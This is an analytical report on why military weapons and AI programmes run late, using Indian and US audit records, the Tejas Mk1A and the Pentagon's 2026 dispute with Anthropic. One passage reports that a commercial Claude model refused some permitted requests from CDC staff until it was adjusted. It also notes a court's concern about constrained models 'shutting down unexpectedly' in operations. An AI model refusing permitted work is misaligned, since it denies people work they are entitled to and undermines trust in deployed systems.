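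Resetting a programme's dates can hide delay, as it did with the Rohini radar, and the long-endurance drone shows how large the effect can be. If the drone programme had finished in August 2023, it would have met the 33-month schedule set in the November 2020 revision. Measured from the first approval, it would have taken 2.3 times as long as planned. Officials can also declare a milestone before the programme is ready for it. The US Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46 tanker in October 2024, but GAO notes that the programme has still not reached a related milestone, "required assets available".

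The way auditors choose projects usually makes a record look worse than it is. The CAG's 2015 air force report left out running projects that were still on schedule, so only the six finished projects can be used to estimate how often projects run late. All six were late. If the true rate were 67 per cent, as in the 2022 audit, the chance of all six being late would be about 9 per cent (0.67⁶). That is weak evidence for a rate above 67 per cent, and far from proof that every project runs late.

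GAO's averages cover major programmes, which normally means those that will need more than $1 billion for development or $4.5 billion for procurement. GAO leaves out classified programmes and the main missile defence system, which has no long-term schedule to measure against. A small software project may therefore run quite differently from the large, openly documented programmes in its averages. Selection is less of a problem in the 2022 Indian audit, which covered both closed and running projects, including many that were on time.

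### Are state-led programmes later than privately built ones?

State laboratories in India and private contractors in the United States both run late, but we can't use these audits to compare their delays because the two countries' auditors measure different things.

Indian and American figures for programme length cover different periods. An Indian project runs from approval until the laboratory closes it, usually before production and sometimes before the service's own trials. An American programme runs until a first unit can use the system. An Indian project planned for five years that takes ten has overrun badly, but it has taken less time than the average American programme and may still have years of work ahead.

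The Indian and American figures also measure different things, since the Indian ones compare the time taken with the time planned and the American averages give only the time taken. A programme that took eleven years was on time if it was planned to take eleven, but took 2.2 times as long as planned if it was planned to take five. Without the original plans for GAO's 43 completed programmes, we can't tell which case is more typical.

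The programmes differ even more in size. The 20 mission mode projects that DRDO closed with key objectives unmet cost an average of about 54 crore rupees each, or roughly $10 million. The programmes GAO reviews are often more than a hundred times larger. If big projects run later than small ones, a simple comparison would make private companies look worse than they are.

The American record supports the narrower conclusion that using private builders does not by itself keep programmes on schedule. Of the programmes GAO reviewed, six have no new delivery date, eight have let interim milestones slip, and three have ended or nearly ended after years of development. In all of them the state wrote the requirement, paid for the work and decided when to accept it. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a military AI project will finish on time because a private company is building it, and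 this record gives no basis for adding delay because a state laboratory is building it.

A fair test would compare similar products from the same country, some designed by state laboratories and some by private firms, and measure each from its first approved date to the same event. India may provide such pairs as private firms win more development work. Figures from South Korea, Turkey, Taiwan, Britain or China would help only if they met the same conditions. Someone forecasting a programme in one of those countries can start from the Indian rates, but should allow a wider range of outcomes because the rates come from another country.

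## Delay from changing requirements

A weapons project can take so long that the armed service no longer wants what it asked for. In August 1997 the Indian navy wrote a requirement for Nagan, a towed sonar for finding submarines. The ministry approved the project in June 1998, for completion by June 2002. In 2009 the laboratory was still working on it, and the navy complained that the technology was obsolete. In November 2010 the navy wrote a more demanding requirement, and in April 2012 the ministry approved a new project to meet it, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 4 of 2014 (Air Force and Navy)* (2014). DRDO later closed the new project, ALTAS, as a success with some parameters unmet.

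Requirement churn, meaning changes to the requirement after development has begun, can be both a result of delay and a cause of it. Threats and technology change during a long development, so the user changes the requirement. This lengthens the development, which leaves time for more changes. DRDO blamed the navy's change of requirement for making Nagan unusable, while the auditors blamed DRDO's delay for making the requirement outdated. These explanations can both be true, since each describes one part of the cycle. But the navy also said in 2009 that Nagan could not detect a submerged submarine, and a change of requirement does not explain that failure.

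### A formula for the loop

Suppose a project should take T0 years. The user makes r changes a year, and each one adds d years of work. If the project ends up taking T years, the user makes r·T changes, which add r·d·T years:

T = T0 + r·d·T, and therefore T = T0 / (1 − r·d)

For a project planned to take five years:

| Changes | Delay from each | r·d | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 6 months | 0.25 | 6.7 years |
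| One a year | 6 months | 0.5 | 10 years |
| One a year | 1 year | 1 | Never finishes |

In the second row, five changes of six months each add two and a half years. The user makes more changes in that time, which add another year and a quarter, and so on, for a total of 10 years. In the third row, each year of work adds another year, so the programme never finishes.

The formula assumes that changes keep arriving at the same rate, that each adds the same delay, that delays don't overlap, and that nobody cancels the project or refuses a change. Real projects break all of these assumptions. A late change usually adds more delay than an early one because engineers have to redo finished work, while two changes that arrive together may add little more delay than one. The result is also very sensitive to r·d when r·d is large. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the estimate from 25 years to 50.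 Values that high indicate that the project is in trouble, but the formula is then a poor way to estimate when it will finish.

Freezing the requirement keeps delays from leaving time for more changes. If the user can make changes only during the first F years, the project takes T0 + r·d·F years in total. With one change a year, each adding six months, and a freeze after two years, the five-year project takes six years instead of ten.

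### What the Indian auditors found

The worst case of changing requirements in the Indian audits is an air-defence gun. In its 2011 audit of the armament laboratory, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) counted nine changes to the gun's requirement after October 1985, affecting its calibre, weight, rate of fire and number of barrels. The laboratory finished a first version in September 1992 that fired 1,200 rounds a minute, although the army had asked for 1,000. In 1993 the laboratory decided on its own to develop a gun that fired 4,200 rounds a minute, which the army did not want. In May 1997 the army wanted one barrel and a weight of no more than 1,500 kg. Fourteen months later it wanted two barrels and a weight of at least 3,500 kg.

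The requirements had changed nine times by January 2007, an average of once every 28 months. The first version had taken more than six years to develop, so any change that forced the designers to start again caused a delay longer than the average gap between changes. In the formula, r·d was above 1. The laboratory never produced a gun that the army accepted.

Other projects started before the service had settled its requirements. DRDO's army engineering laboratory built a mine flail to a draft requirement for a lane 4 metres wide and 25 cm deep. A mine flail clears a path by beating the ground ahead of a tank. The final requirement was for 4.5 metres and 30 cm, so the army rejected the flail. DRDO then started a new project costing 49.85 crore rupees, more than six times the cost of the first.

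The ministry replied that waiting for a final requirement would also waste time, because the army takes so long to write one. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India rejected this argument in its 2012 audit of that laboratory, because a firm requirement makes acceptance more likely. Yet when the auditors sorted 12 disappointing projects by cause, they blamed an early start for only one, the flail, and later changes by users for none. They attributed three to technical failure and three to delays that often made the technology obsolete.

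Users and laboratories also disagreed about what counted as success. The ministry claimed 31 successes among the armament laboratory's 46 closed projects, while the CAG accepted only the 13 that went into production. In two of the disputed cases, DRDO had met the original requirement but the user had since changed it. In six others, the user had no need for the product. The naval laboratories judged systems by whether they met the written requirement, while the navy judged them by whether they worked in operational conditions. DRDO complained, for example, that the navy had tested its Maareech torpedo defence system for tactical performance rather than for whether it functioned.

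The naval audit covered 24 projects for which the navy had written a requirement. Of these, 21 ran late, which is the source of the 87 per cent figure for naval laboratories. The CAG named eight late projects whose requirements had arrived late or changed. In a rough comparison that measures delay to the latest approved completion dates, the median slip ratio was about 3 for those eight and about 1.7 for the other 13 late projects.

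That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The auditors examined only nine projects in detail, all of which had failed to reach service, so they could have missed requirement changes in the rest. Of those nine, the two without a late or changed requirement had ratios of 3.0 and 3.5, while the median of the other seven was 2.7. A project that runs late for other reasons also has more time to collect changes. The Indian audits therefore show that requirement changes are common in failed projects, but forecasters can't use them to estimate how many months these changes add on average. That estimate would require audits that recorded every change in both successful and failed projects.

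### The Arjun tank

The army wrote its first requirement for the Arjun tank in August 1972, and the government approved the project in May 1974. DRDO was to begin limited production in April 1983 and bulk production a year later. The requirement changed several times, according to *Design and Development of Main Battle Tank* (2000), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, which examines audit findings for India's parliament. The last major revision came in November 1985, 19 months after bulk production was due to start. The ministry told the committee that the tank in the 1985 requirement was significantly different from the one planned in 1974.

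By 1989 the army had found that the prototypes were overweight and very unreliable, and that their engines overheated. In 1994, after more failed trials, the army and DRDO agreed on ten conditions for accepting the tank. The army regarded these as a temporary lowering of the 1985 requirement, but two of them were new, including an all-electric drive to turn the turret. DRDO closed the project in March 1995, after spending about 307 crore rupees against a first estimate of 15.5 crore. The ministry counted eight of the conditions as met by 1999 and nine by 2003, leaving the electric drive as a separate project.

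The army ordered 124 tanks in March 2000. In December 2003 the Public Accounts Committee complained in *Design and Development of Main Battle Tank* that the factory had not completed a single one. The factory finished the first five within months, and in 2004 the defence minister's scientific adviser confirmed that the design was frozen. But CAG's *Report No. 35 of 2014* records 316 design amendments between then and August 2010.

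One of the later changes to the Arjun's requirements was especially disruptive. In February 2007, after the factory had built 53 tanks, army inspectors found that water leaked into the crew compartment in shallow river crossings. The army asked for no leakage at all, although it allowed 2.5 litres in the Russian-designed T-90. The factory reworked all 53 tanks for only 84 lakh rupees (8.4 million), but the army had received just 14 Arjuns by March 2008. In November 2007 the ministry ordered more T-90s for 4,913 crore rupees, and the CAG considered the disruption to the Arjun a significant reason for the purchase. In comparative trials in 2010 the two tanks scored almost the same, 75.0 for the T-90 and 72.5 for the Arjun.

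Changing requirements made the Arjun much later, but it would have been very late without them. Its slip ratio, measured from approval to the first limited production, is about 3.3. Even if the 1985 revision had restarted the original schedule from the beginning, limited production would still have begun after about twice the planned time. The ministry blamed the lack of a suitable imported engine and poor manufacturing and test facilities, as well as the army's changing view of the threat. The head of DRDO admitted to the committee that the technology challenges "were not properly understood".

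### Why users change requirements and developers object

In 2010 the army defended its changes to the air-defence gun by saying that the features it first asked for had become outdated over 20 years and that the gun had to match the expected air threat. This is a strong argument, because a gun that met the 1985 requirement perfectly in 2005 might have been useless.

Sticking to a requirement does not guarantee a useful product either. The navy asked for a sonar to drive enemy divers away from the harbour at Karwar. DRDO closed the project in 2011, saying it had met every requirement. The navy refused the sonar because it did not stop divers instantly and caused acute discomfort to the crews of India's own submarines. Some requirements were impossible. The army wanted a mortar with a range of 10 km that was light enough for men and mules to carry, and conceded in 2004 that nobody sold one.

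Developers mostly complain that requirements change too late. The ministry agreed with the auditors that frequent changes to a wire-guided torpedo, especially near the end of the project, had kept DRDO from finishing it. The navy had switched the torpedo from one class of submarine to another and then to surface ships, and in 2005 it rejected the weapon because the requirement was out of date. Developers can also be at fault. DRDO said that a new requirement in August 2005 had made it restart another torpedo, Varunastra, from scratch, but the navy pointed out that sea trials had begun that December, which would have been very soon after a restart. The CAG found that the specifications had changed and blamed both sides for the delay.

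A project can sometimes satisfy both the developer and the military by putting a change into the next version, but the military has to agree to wait. In 2000 DRDO began work on a vehicle that would lay munitions up to 70 metres away. The army raised the distance to 300 metres, and DRDO built a prototype that met this requirement. In 2004 the army asked for 750 metres and a launcher that could turn through 330 degrees. DRDO offered to keep the existing design as the first version and develop the turning launcher for a second. The army wrote a new requirement instead, and the project closed with nothing in service.

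Leading commercial firms work much as DRDO had suggested, through iterative development. They review user needs and the business case at least every six months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). These reviews cause little delay because most changes wait for the next release. Iteration doesn't help if the customer buys large numbers of each version before it works. The US Army has tried three times since 2018 to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. It produced nearly 10,000 headsets across the first two versions, which fell short of soldiers' needs and are going into storage.

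### The end of the Pentagon's joint requirements process

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), its formal process for defining what new weapons had to do and how to evaluate them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform* reports that Hegseth also told a council of senior officers to stop approving the requirements of individual services. Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process* reports that the memo ending JCIDS also set up a board to align requirements with funding.

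The argument for abolishing JCIDS is that it was too slow. Patt and Greenwalt's *Required to Fail* puts the time needed to approve a requirement at more than 800 days, during which technology kept advancing. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Pentagon) argued in the November version of its memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), that credible deterrence depends on fielding new technology faster. American programmes averaged 12 years under the old process.

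The argument against ending JCIDS is that the process, although slow, made the services say what they needed. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, calls it a "slow but clarifying mechanism" and warns that, without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build and officials may not know what to buy. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), an official from one of the services asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" *Taking down JCIDS is the right move* (2025), a Defense News opinion article, backed the decision but called what would follow crucial.

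Frequent enough changes in requirements would cancel the time saved by removing the old approval stage. Under the formula, a five-year project with one change every two years, each adding six months, needs 6.7 years of development. Approval adds about 2.2 years, for a total of 8.9. Without the approval stage, the project would take just as long if less settled requirements led to a change every 14 months, and it would finish sooner if changes came less often than that.

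It is too early to know which way this has gone, because few programmes could have started and finished under the new rules. The early signs are mixed at best. On 3 December 2026 GAO published another *Weapon Systems Acquisition* report, on the armed services' own reforms of how they set requirements and manage groups of programmes, and warned in its title that they "Risk Missing Goals".

### Churn in military AI

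Tank designers may face a new threat every few years, but a company can release a new general-purpose AI model every few months. Steckler contrasts weapons programmes lasting 20 years with AI innovation cycles that run in weeks. The armed service does not have to change its requirement when a new model comes out, but commanders who have seen the new model may not want to field the old one. Each switch takes time because the team has to connect the new model to military systems and retest it.

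Suppose a team plans to deliver a planning assistant in two years and adopts a new model every six months, so that r is 2. The cost of each switch decides the outcome:

| Delay from each new model | r·d | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.17 | 2.4 years |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 4 years |
| 6 months | 1 | Never finishes |

The team could also adopt only one new model a year. If each switch takes three months, the project would take about 2.7 years instead of four, but users would get a somewhat older model. This works only if the supplier keeps the older version available, so it is worth checking how long the contract promises support.

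Changes in how people use the system may cause longer delays than changes of model. An army might ask for software that summarises reports and then, after a successful trial, want it to recommend actions as well. The developers would have to rethink what data the software can see, who approves its suggestions and what tests must show. Bhonsle said that India was still writing its doctrine for AI. In a country in that position, a project approved now may begin from a draft requirement, much as the mine flail did.

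How long each change takes depends on the type of system. Developers can often adapt decision-support software to a new requirement in a few weeks if its connections to other systems stay the same. For an autonomous drone, a new requirement can mean a different camera or a larger processor, which adds weight and uses more power, and the delay becomes more like those in the tank and gun projects.

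A forecaster who starts from the Indian base rates should not multiply them by the full formula, because those projects had requirement changes too and the delay is already in the figures. Only the difference between the new project and the old ones should count. If r·d was x in the reference class and y in the new project, the adjustment is:

(1 − x) / (1 − y)

With x at 0.2 and y at 0.4, the forecast duration grows by a third (0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33). Nobody has published values of x for the Indian projects, so it makes sense to try several values. The best guide to y is the project's own history of how many changes there have been since approval, how long each one took to absorb, and whether the service ever signed a final requirement.

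## Delay from integration and outside suppliers

Even when a service does not change its requirements, a project can run late because its parts do not work together or because a supplier delivers one late. India's Tejas fighter has had both problems. The air force was due to receive the latest version, the Mk1A, in early 2024. By late November 2026 it had received none, although the manufacturer had finished 27 airframes.

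### Why parts that work alone fail together

Engineers test each part of a system under assumptions about the other parts. A radar may pass every test on a bench with a steady power supply and nothing else transmitting nearby. In an aircraft, it shares power with other equipment and sits close to a jammer that may use similar frequencies. It also has to send target positions to the weapons computer in the right format within a fraction of a second. The aircraft can fail even when every part meets its own specifications, because the fault lies in how two parts interact.

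The number of pairs that might interact grows much faster than the number of parts. For n parts:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

The table adds two probabilities. The first is based on each part having a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time. The second is based on an invented 2 per cent chance that any given pair of parts has a hidden fault.

| Parts | Pairs | Chance that every part is on time | Chance that no pair has a fault |
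|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 45 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 190 | 12% | 2% |

If ten independent suppliers each have a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Raising that to 90 per cent would require each supplier to be about 99 per cent reliable.

Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which they often are not. If a budget freeze is the only thing that delays suppliers, it delays all of them at once, and the chance that all ten are on time rises to 90 per cent. The real figure is usually between 35 and 90 per cent. Many pairs of parts also never interact. Designers can reduce the number of connections further by linking every part to one shared data network, so 20 parts need 20 connections instead of 190, but one part can still overheat another.

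A system has to wait for its last part, so it can be delayed much longer than its average part. If each of ten parts has an independent 10 per cent chance of arriving 12 months late, the average delay is 1.2 months for a part but 7.8 months for the system, because there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one part is late. Averaging the suppliers' progress reports will therefore give a completion date that is much too early.

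Integration also comes near the end of a project, when changes are expensive. If engineers fix a fault by changing the radar's software, they may have to retest the radar with everything connected to it.

### The original Tejas

India's government approved the Tejas in 1983 to replace the air force's Soviet-designed MiG-21s. The air force hoped to have it in service by the mid-1990s. A prototype first flew in January 2001, and the air force formed its first Tejas squadron in July 2016. Entry into service took 33 years instead of the planned 12 or so, a slip ratio of roughly 2.75.

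DRDO had tried to develop several difficult components in India at once, including the engine, the radar and the flight-control software that keeps the aircraft stable. The Indian engine, the Kaveri, never produced enough thrust for its weight. In 2008 officials stopped waiting for it and kept the American engine that had powered the prototypes. Foreign help could also be cut off, as it was when American sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests ended a US company's work on the flight-control software.

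The last two MiG-21 squadrons retired in September 2025, according to *Second batch of 97 Tejas Mk1As to start arriving next year* (Rana, 2026). That left the air force with 29 fighter squadrons against an authorised 42.5, so it badly needs the Mk1A.

### The Mk1A

The Mk1A looked much less risky than the original aircraft because it updates a fighter the air force already flies. Its main additions are an Israeli radar that steers its beam electronically and an electronic warfare system called Angad, which must work alongside the radar.

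The ministry signed a contract with the state-owned manufacturer, Hindustan Aeronautics (HAL), in February 2021. It covered 83 aircraft for 48,000 crore rupees. Deliveries were to begin in February 2024, and HAL now aims to deliver a first squadron of 16 to 18 aircraft by March 2027, according to Rana (2026), in *IAF and HAL to meet after mid-October to finalise Tejas Mk1A induction*. The plan was therefore 36 months and the current forecast is 73:

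slip ratio = 73 ÷ 36 = 2.0

Rana's September article gives March 2024 as the first due date, which lowers the ratio only from 2.03 to 1.97. Taking about twice the planned time is a poor result for an update, so forecasters should not assume that every update will go as quickly as the F-15EX did.

The date of the first delivery moved even when delivery seemed close. HAL's chairman, Ravi Kota, told investors that handovers would begin in August or September 2026. *Tejas Mk-1A induction likely in a month or two* (Rana, 2026) reports that on 22 September the air force's vice chief, Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, expected the first aircraft within a month or two. On 24 November, Hindustan Times' *First batch of delayed LCAs to be delivered by March* (2026) reported that HAL had resolved the hardware problems but still had software issues. HAL's completion date for the whole order has moved to 2031.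 The ministry has ordered 97 more aircraft, with the first due in September 2027.

Officials kept describing the aircraft as nearly finished. Sanjeev Kumar, the ministry's secretary for defence production, said that it was about 90 per cent ready and that the remaining work was mostly integrating certain weapons, according to India Gazette's *Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit reviews Tejas Mk1A, indigenous aviation projects*. In September 2026 Kota put the programme at 90 to 95 per cent complete. At the average pace of the 67 months since the contract, the remaining work would take between three and a half and seven and a half months. That fits the March target, but integration is usually harder than the work before it, and Kumar warned that his figure "does not mean 90-10".

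Counting the scarcest part is more useful than counting airframes. In September HAL had 27 airframes and 10 engines, but no aircraft were ready for delivery because it had no radar and weapons software that the air force would accept. Even with the software done, 10 engines would have allowed at most 10 aircraft.

### Who or what delayed the Mk1A

HAL has blamed the engines for the delay. In 2021 it agreed to buy 99 from the American company GE Aerospace for $716 million. The first arrived in March 2025, and one of the first six failed its acceptance inspection (Rana 2026, *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters*). In April 2026 HAL's chairman at the time said that GE had promised 20 engines between June and December, but it had delivered only four of them by the end of August. HAL has charged GE a contractual penalty for late delivery. Kota also acknowledged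 that "one or two issues" with the first batch needed more testing.

The ministry agrees about the engines and adds that HAL and DRDO are still developing the aircraft while HAL builds it. Kumar said development and delivery "go hand in hand" at this stage, and that the makers have to integrate the radar and weapons to the customer's satisfaction. But the ministry has warned HAL that it may have to pay a penalty of its own.

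The air force wants an aircraft that is ready for combat on delivery. It told HAL where the Mk1A fell short of the specification, according to The Week's *Will HAL be penalised for Tejas Mk1A delays?* (2026). It made some concessions, and in June 2026 it was considering more. But it would not give up missile firing trials or validation of the full weapons package, as Rana (2026) reports in *Defence Ministry mulls financial penalty on HAL for Tejas Mk1A delays*. By November it was insisting on the full capability.

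The first engine arrived 13 months after the first aircraft was due, so HAL could hardly have delivered on time even if the radar had worked perfectly. But HAL has had at least one new engine since March 2025, and the air force has still not received any of the aircraft, so unfinished integration has been the more important cause of delay since then.

The two delays also overlapped. If GE had delivered every engine on time, the software would probably still have been unfinished in November 2026, and the first delivery might not have come any earlier. Late engines may have slowed the flight tests or given HAL less reason to hurry. Still, a project may not recover quickly once its best-known problem is solved, because another problem may also have been delaying it.

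The air force could have accepted less capable aircraft and asked HAL to upgrade them later. That would have filled some empty squadrons, and the aircraft would have counted as delivered sooner. But pilots would have had fighters with unproven weapons, and a reliably fielded aircraft might have taken just as long.

### Connecting AI to networks, sensors and data

Decision-support software has to connect to many other systems. A planning assistant for a headquarters might have to read stock records, maintenance logs, weather forecasts and intelligence reports. These are often on separate networks with different levels of secrecy, built by engineers who did not expect an AI system to use them. An assistant that draws on 20 existing systems needs up to 20 new connections, each with its own owner, format and security rules.

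The data may not be ready either. Steckler reports that the manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to US Army programmes, said in 2024 that the army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Labels record what an image or file contains, and without them a team has little to train or test its software against. The US Navy was keeping only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. Teams have to prepare the data before integration can finish, but announcements of new AI tools seldom include this work in the schedule.

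Onboard autonomy also has the older kind of integration problem. Better software needs more computing power, which means more weight and a shorter flight. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions, so laboratory results are weak evidence of how well a drone will detect objects. Larger aircraft, such as the drone wingmen the United States is developing for its fighters, have more room for computers.

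Programmes can avoid some integration work by using a general-purpose model unmodified, but the standard version may not suit the job. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some staff requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. General-purpose models are much easier to adjust than a fighter's radar software, which is one reason to expect shorter integration delays for them.

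### Whether units switch it on

Even when a system works technically, a force still has to integrate it into its operations. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the AI in combat. The decision was reasonable for someone responsible for a crew, but it meant the ship was not using software the navy had already supplied.

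The US Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones took much longer to fail. The retired colonel who commanded the brigade in an earlier experiment in Iraq said that the pairing raised the mission success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. In 2014 the army began putting Apaches and Shadows under one command. The manufacturer had designed the Shadow to work with the Apache, and Apache pilots could take control of the drone from the cockpit.

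The Shadow drone took too long to launch, could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and gave busy pilots more to do. Units began leaving it behind on combat deployments. But the army continued the programme until 2025 and was still publishing papers supporting it in 2024. Steckler, a former army aviator, recalls that the army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft.

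The deployments were better evidence for a forecaster than the papers or the award. For AI software, the equivalent would be how often ordinary units use it voluntarily. The number of licences issued or staff trained is much weaker evidence.

Users' reluctance can substantially lower a forecast. Suppose an assistant has an 80 per cent chance of working with real military data by a certain date. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that engineers have connected it to the necessary networks, and if they have, a 60 per cent chance that ordinary units use it routinely. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent, although each of the three probabilities is above 50 per cent.

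Even proven equipment takes time to introduce. In May 2023 the United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots soon began training. The first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and the pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. Ukraine was at war and the F-16 had been in service elsewhere for decades, so there were unusually few reasons for delay.

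### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A military that builds an agent on a private company's model depends on that company, much as HAL depends on GE. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should decide how the military may use such a model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by 2026 it was part of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two.

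The Pentagon holds that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

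Anthropic says it accepts the military's authority over military decisions, but argues that today's models are not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. It also argues that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company said that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that its restrictions were only contract terms. It told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation in question, and offered to help with a move to another supplier.

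Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept all lawful uses of its products, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

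Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation made under the older law, which covers sabotage by an adversary, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that the government had backed away from its claim about secret access to Claude, and that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers.

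On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The judges cited the prospect of overly constrained AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

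On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to use Claude again.

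### Depending on an engine and depending on a model

The two rulings raise the question of how much control a supplier has over a model it has already delivered, which matters for any military AI project. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, an installed Claude model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The appeals court majority put more weight on future versions, which Anthropic shapes through training, and wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

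A military that has a working copy of an AI model can keep using it through a dispute with the supplier, as long as the copy runs on the military's own systems and the contract still allows its use. But it will fall behind militaries that adopt newer models.

| | Fighter engine | Private AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What can run short | Engines, since every aircraft needs one | Permission to use the model, and newer versions |
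| If supply stops | Fitted engines run until they need parts | An installed copy still works but becomes dated |
| Replacing the supplier | Redesign part of the aircraft and repeat the flight tests | Connect another model and repeat the tests |
| Who might end the supply | The manufacturer or its government | The company, its government or the customer |

Replacing an AI model should normally be quicker than replacing a fighter engine. India spent decades trying to develop its own engine, while the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude. But the 180 days are only an official deadline for removal, and teams also have to connect and test a replacement. A new supplier may also need security approval, which took Anthropic 18 months for top-secret work.

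Suppliers can demand more when they face less competition. Rana reports in the June article on engines that GE has asked for about three times the previous price for engines for prototypes of India's planned stealth fighter. Hegseth, by contrast, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. But having several vendors gives little protection if a project's software works with only one of them. An Indian ministry that built an agent on an American model would be especially vulnerable, because either the company or the US government could interrupt the supply.

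In a forecast, losing a supplier is better treated as an event that may or may not happen than as a small delay added to every project. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its model supplier (an invented figure). Its chance of keeping the supplier for three years is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If each loss delays the project by six months, the average delay is 3.6 months (0.6 expected losses × 6). If each replacement needs an 18-month clearance, the average is 10.8 months. Neither average is a likely outcome, because about half of such projects would lose no time and the rest would lose at least six months in the first case or 18 in the second.

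The contract and design usually give some idea of which group a project will fall into. Useful signs are whether the military has its own copy of the model, whether both sides have agreed on the permitted uses, and whether the team has run the system with a second model.

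## Weak testing and the time needed to assure an AI system

Testing comes near the end of a weapons programme, so earlier delays tend to cut into it. A programme that is already late can keep its official date by shortening the tests. GAO saw the conditions for this in the eight American programmes that postponed steps such as operational testing without moving their IOC dates. The date then looks achievable for longer than it should, because nobody has run the trials that would show the system isn't ready.

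### Faults that short tests miss

Suppose a new system has 20 serious faults, each with a 2 per cent chance of showing up in any one trial. The chance that n trials reveal a particular fault is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance of finding each fault | Faults found, on average | Faults left for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4 | 16 |
| 50 | 64% | 13 | 7 |
| 200 | 98% | Nearly 20 | Usually none |

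If each fault takes engineers a month to fix, a manager who stops after 10 trials with four faults found expects four months of repairs, but the system needs 20. The other 16 faults appear after ordinary units have the system, when the factory may already have built dozens of copies that need the same repair. India's tank factory had built 53 Arjuns when army inspectors found that water leaked into the crew compartment, and it had to rework all of them. Real faults also vary in how easy they are to find. Testers find the obvious ones early, so the faults left for users tend to be rare and hard to reproduce.

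Steckler describes two American programmes that show how much time can pass between a working prototype and a usable weapon. One began in 2011, when American forces made an urgent request for what became the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting. The navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. It was not cleared for operations until 2019, six years after that first flight. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the navy decided to retire the aircraft and stop testing it.

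The MQ-8C was assessed for years, and its accidents could also have come from crews or maintenance, so it is not a simple case of too little testing. It does show forecasters that early milestones can be misleading. In 2013 the programme looked unusually fast, but the flying prototype was almost no guide to when the navy could use the aircraft.

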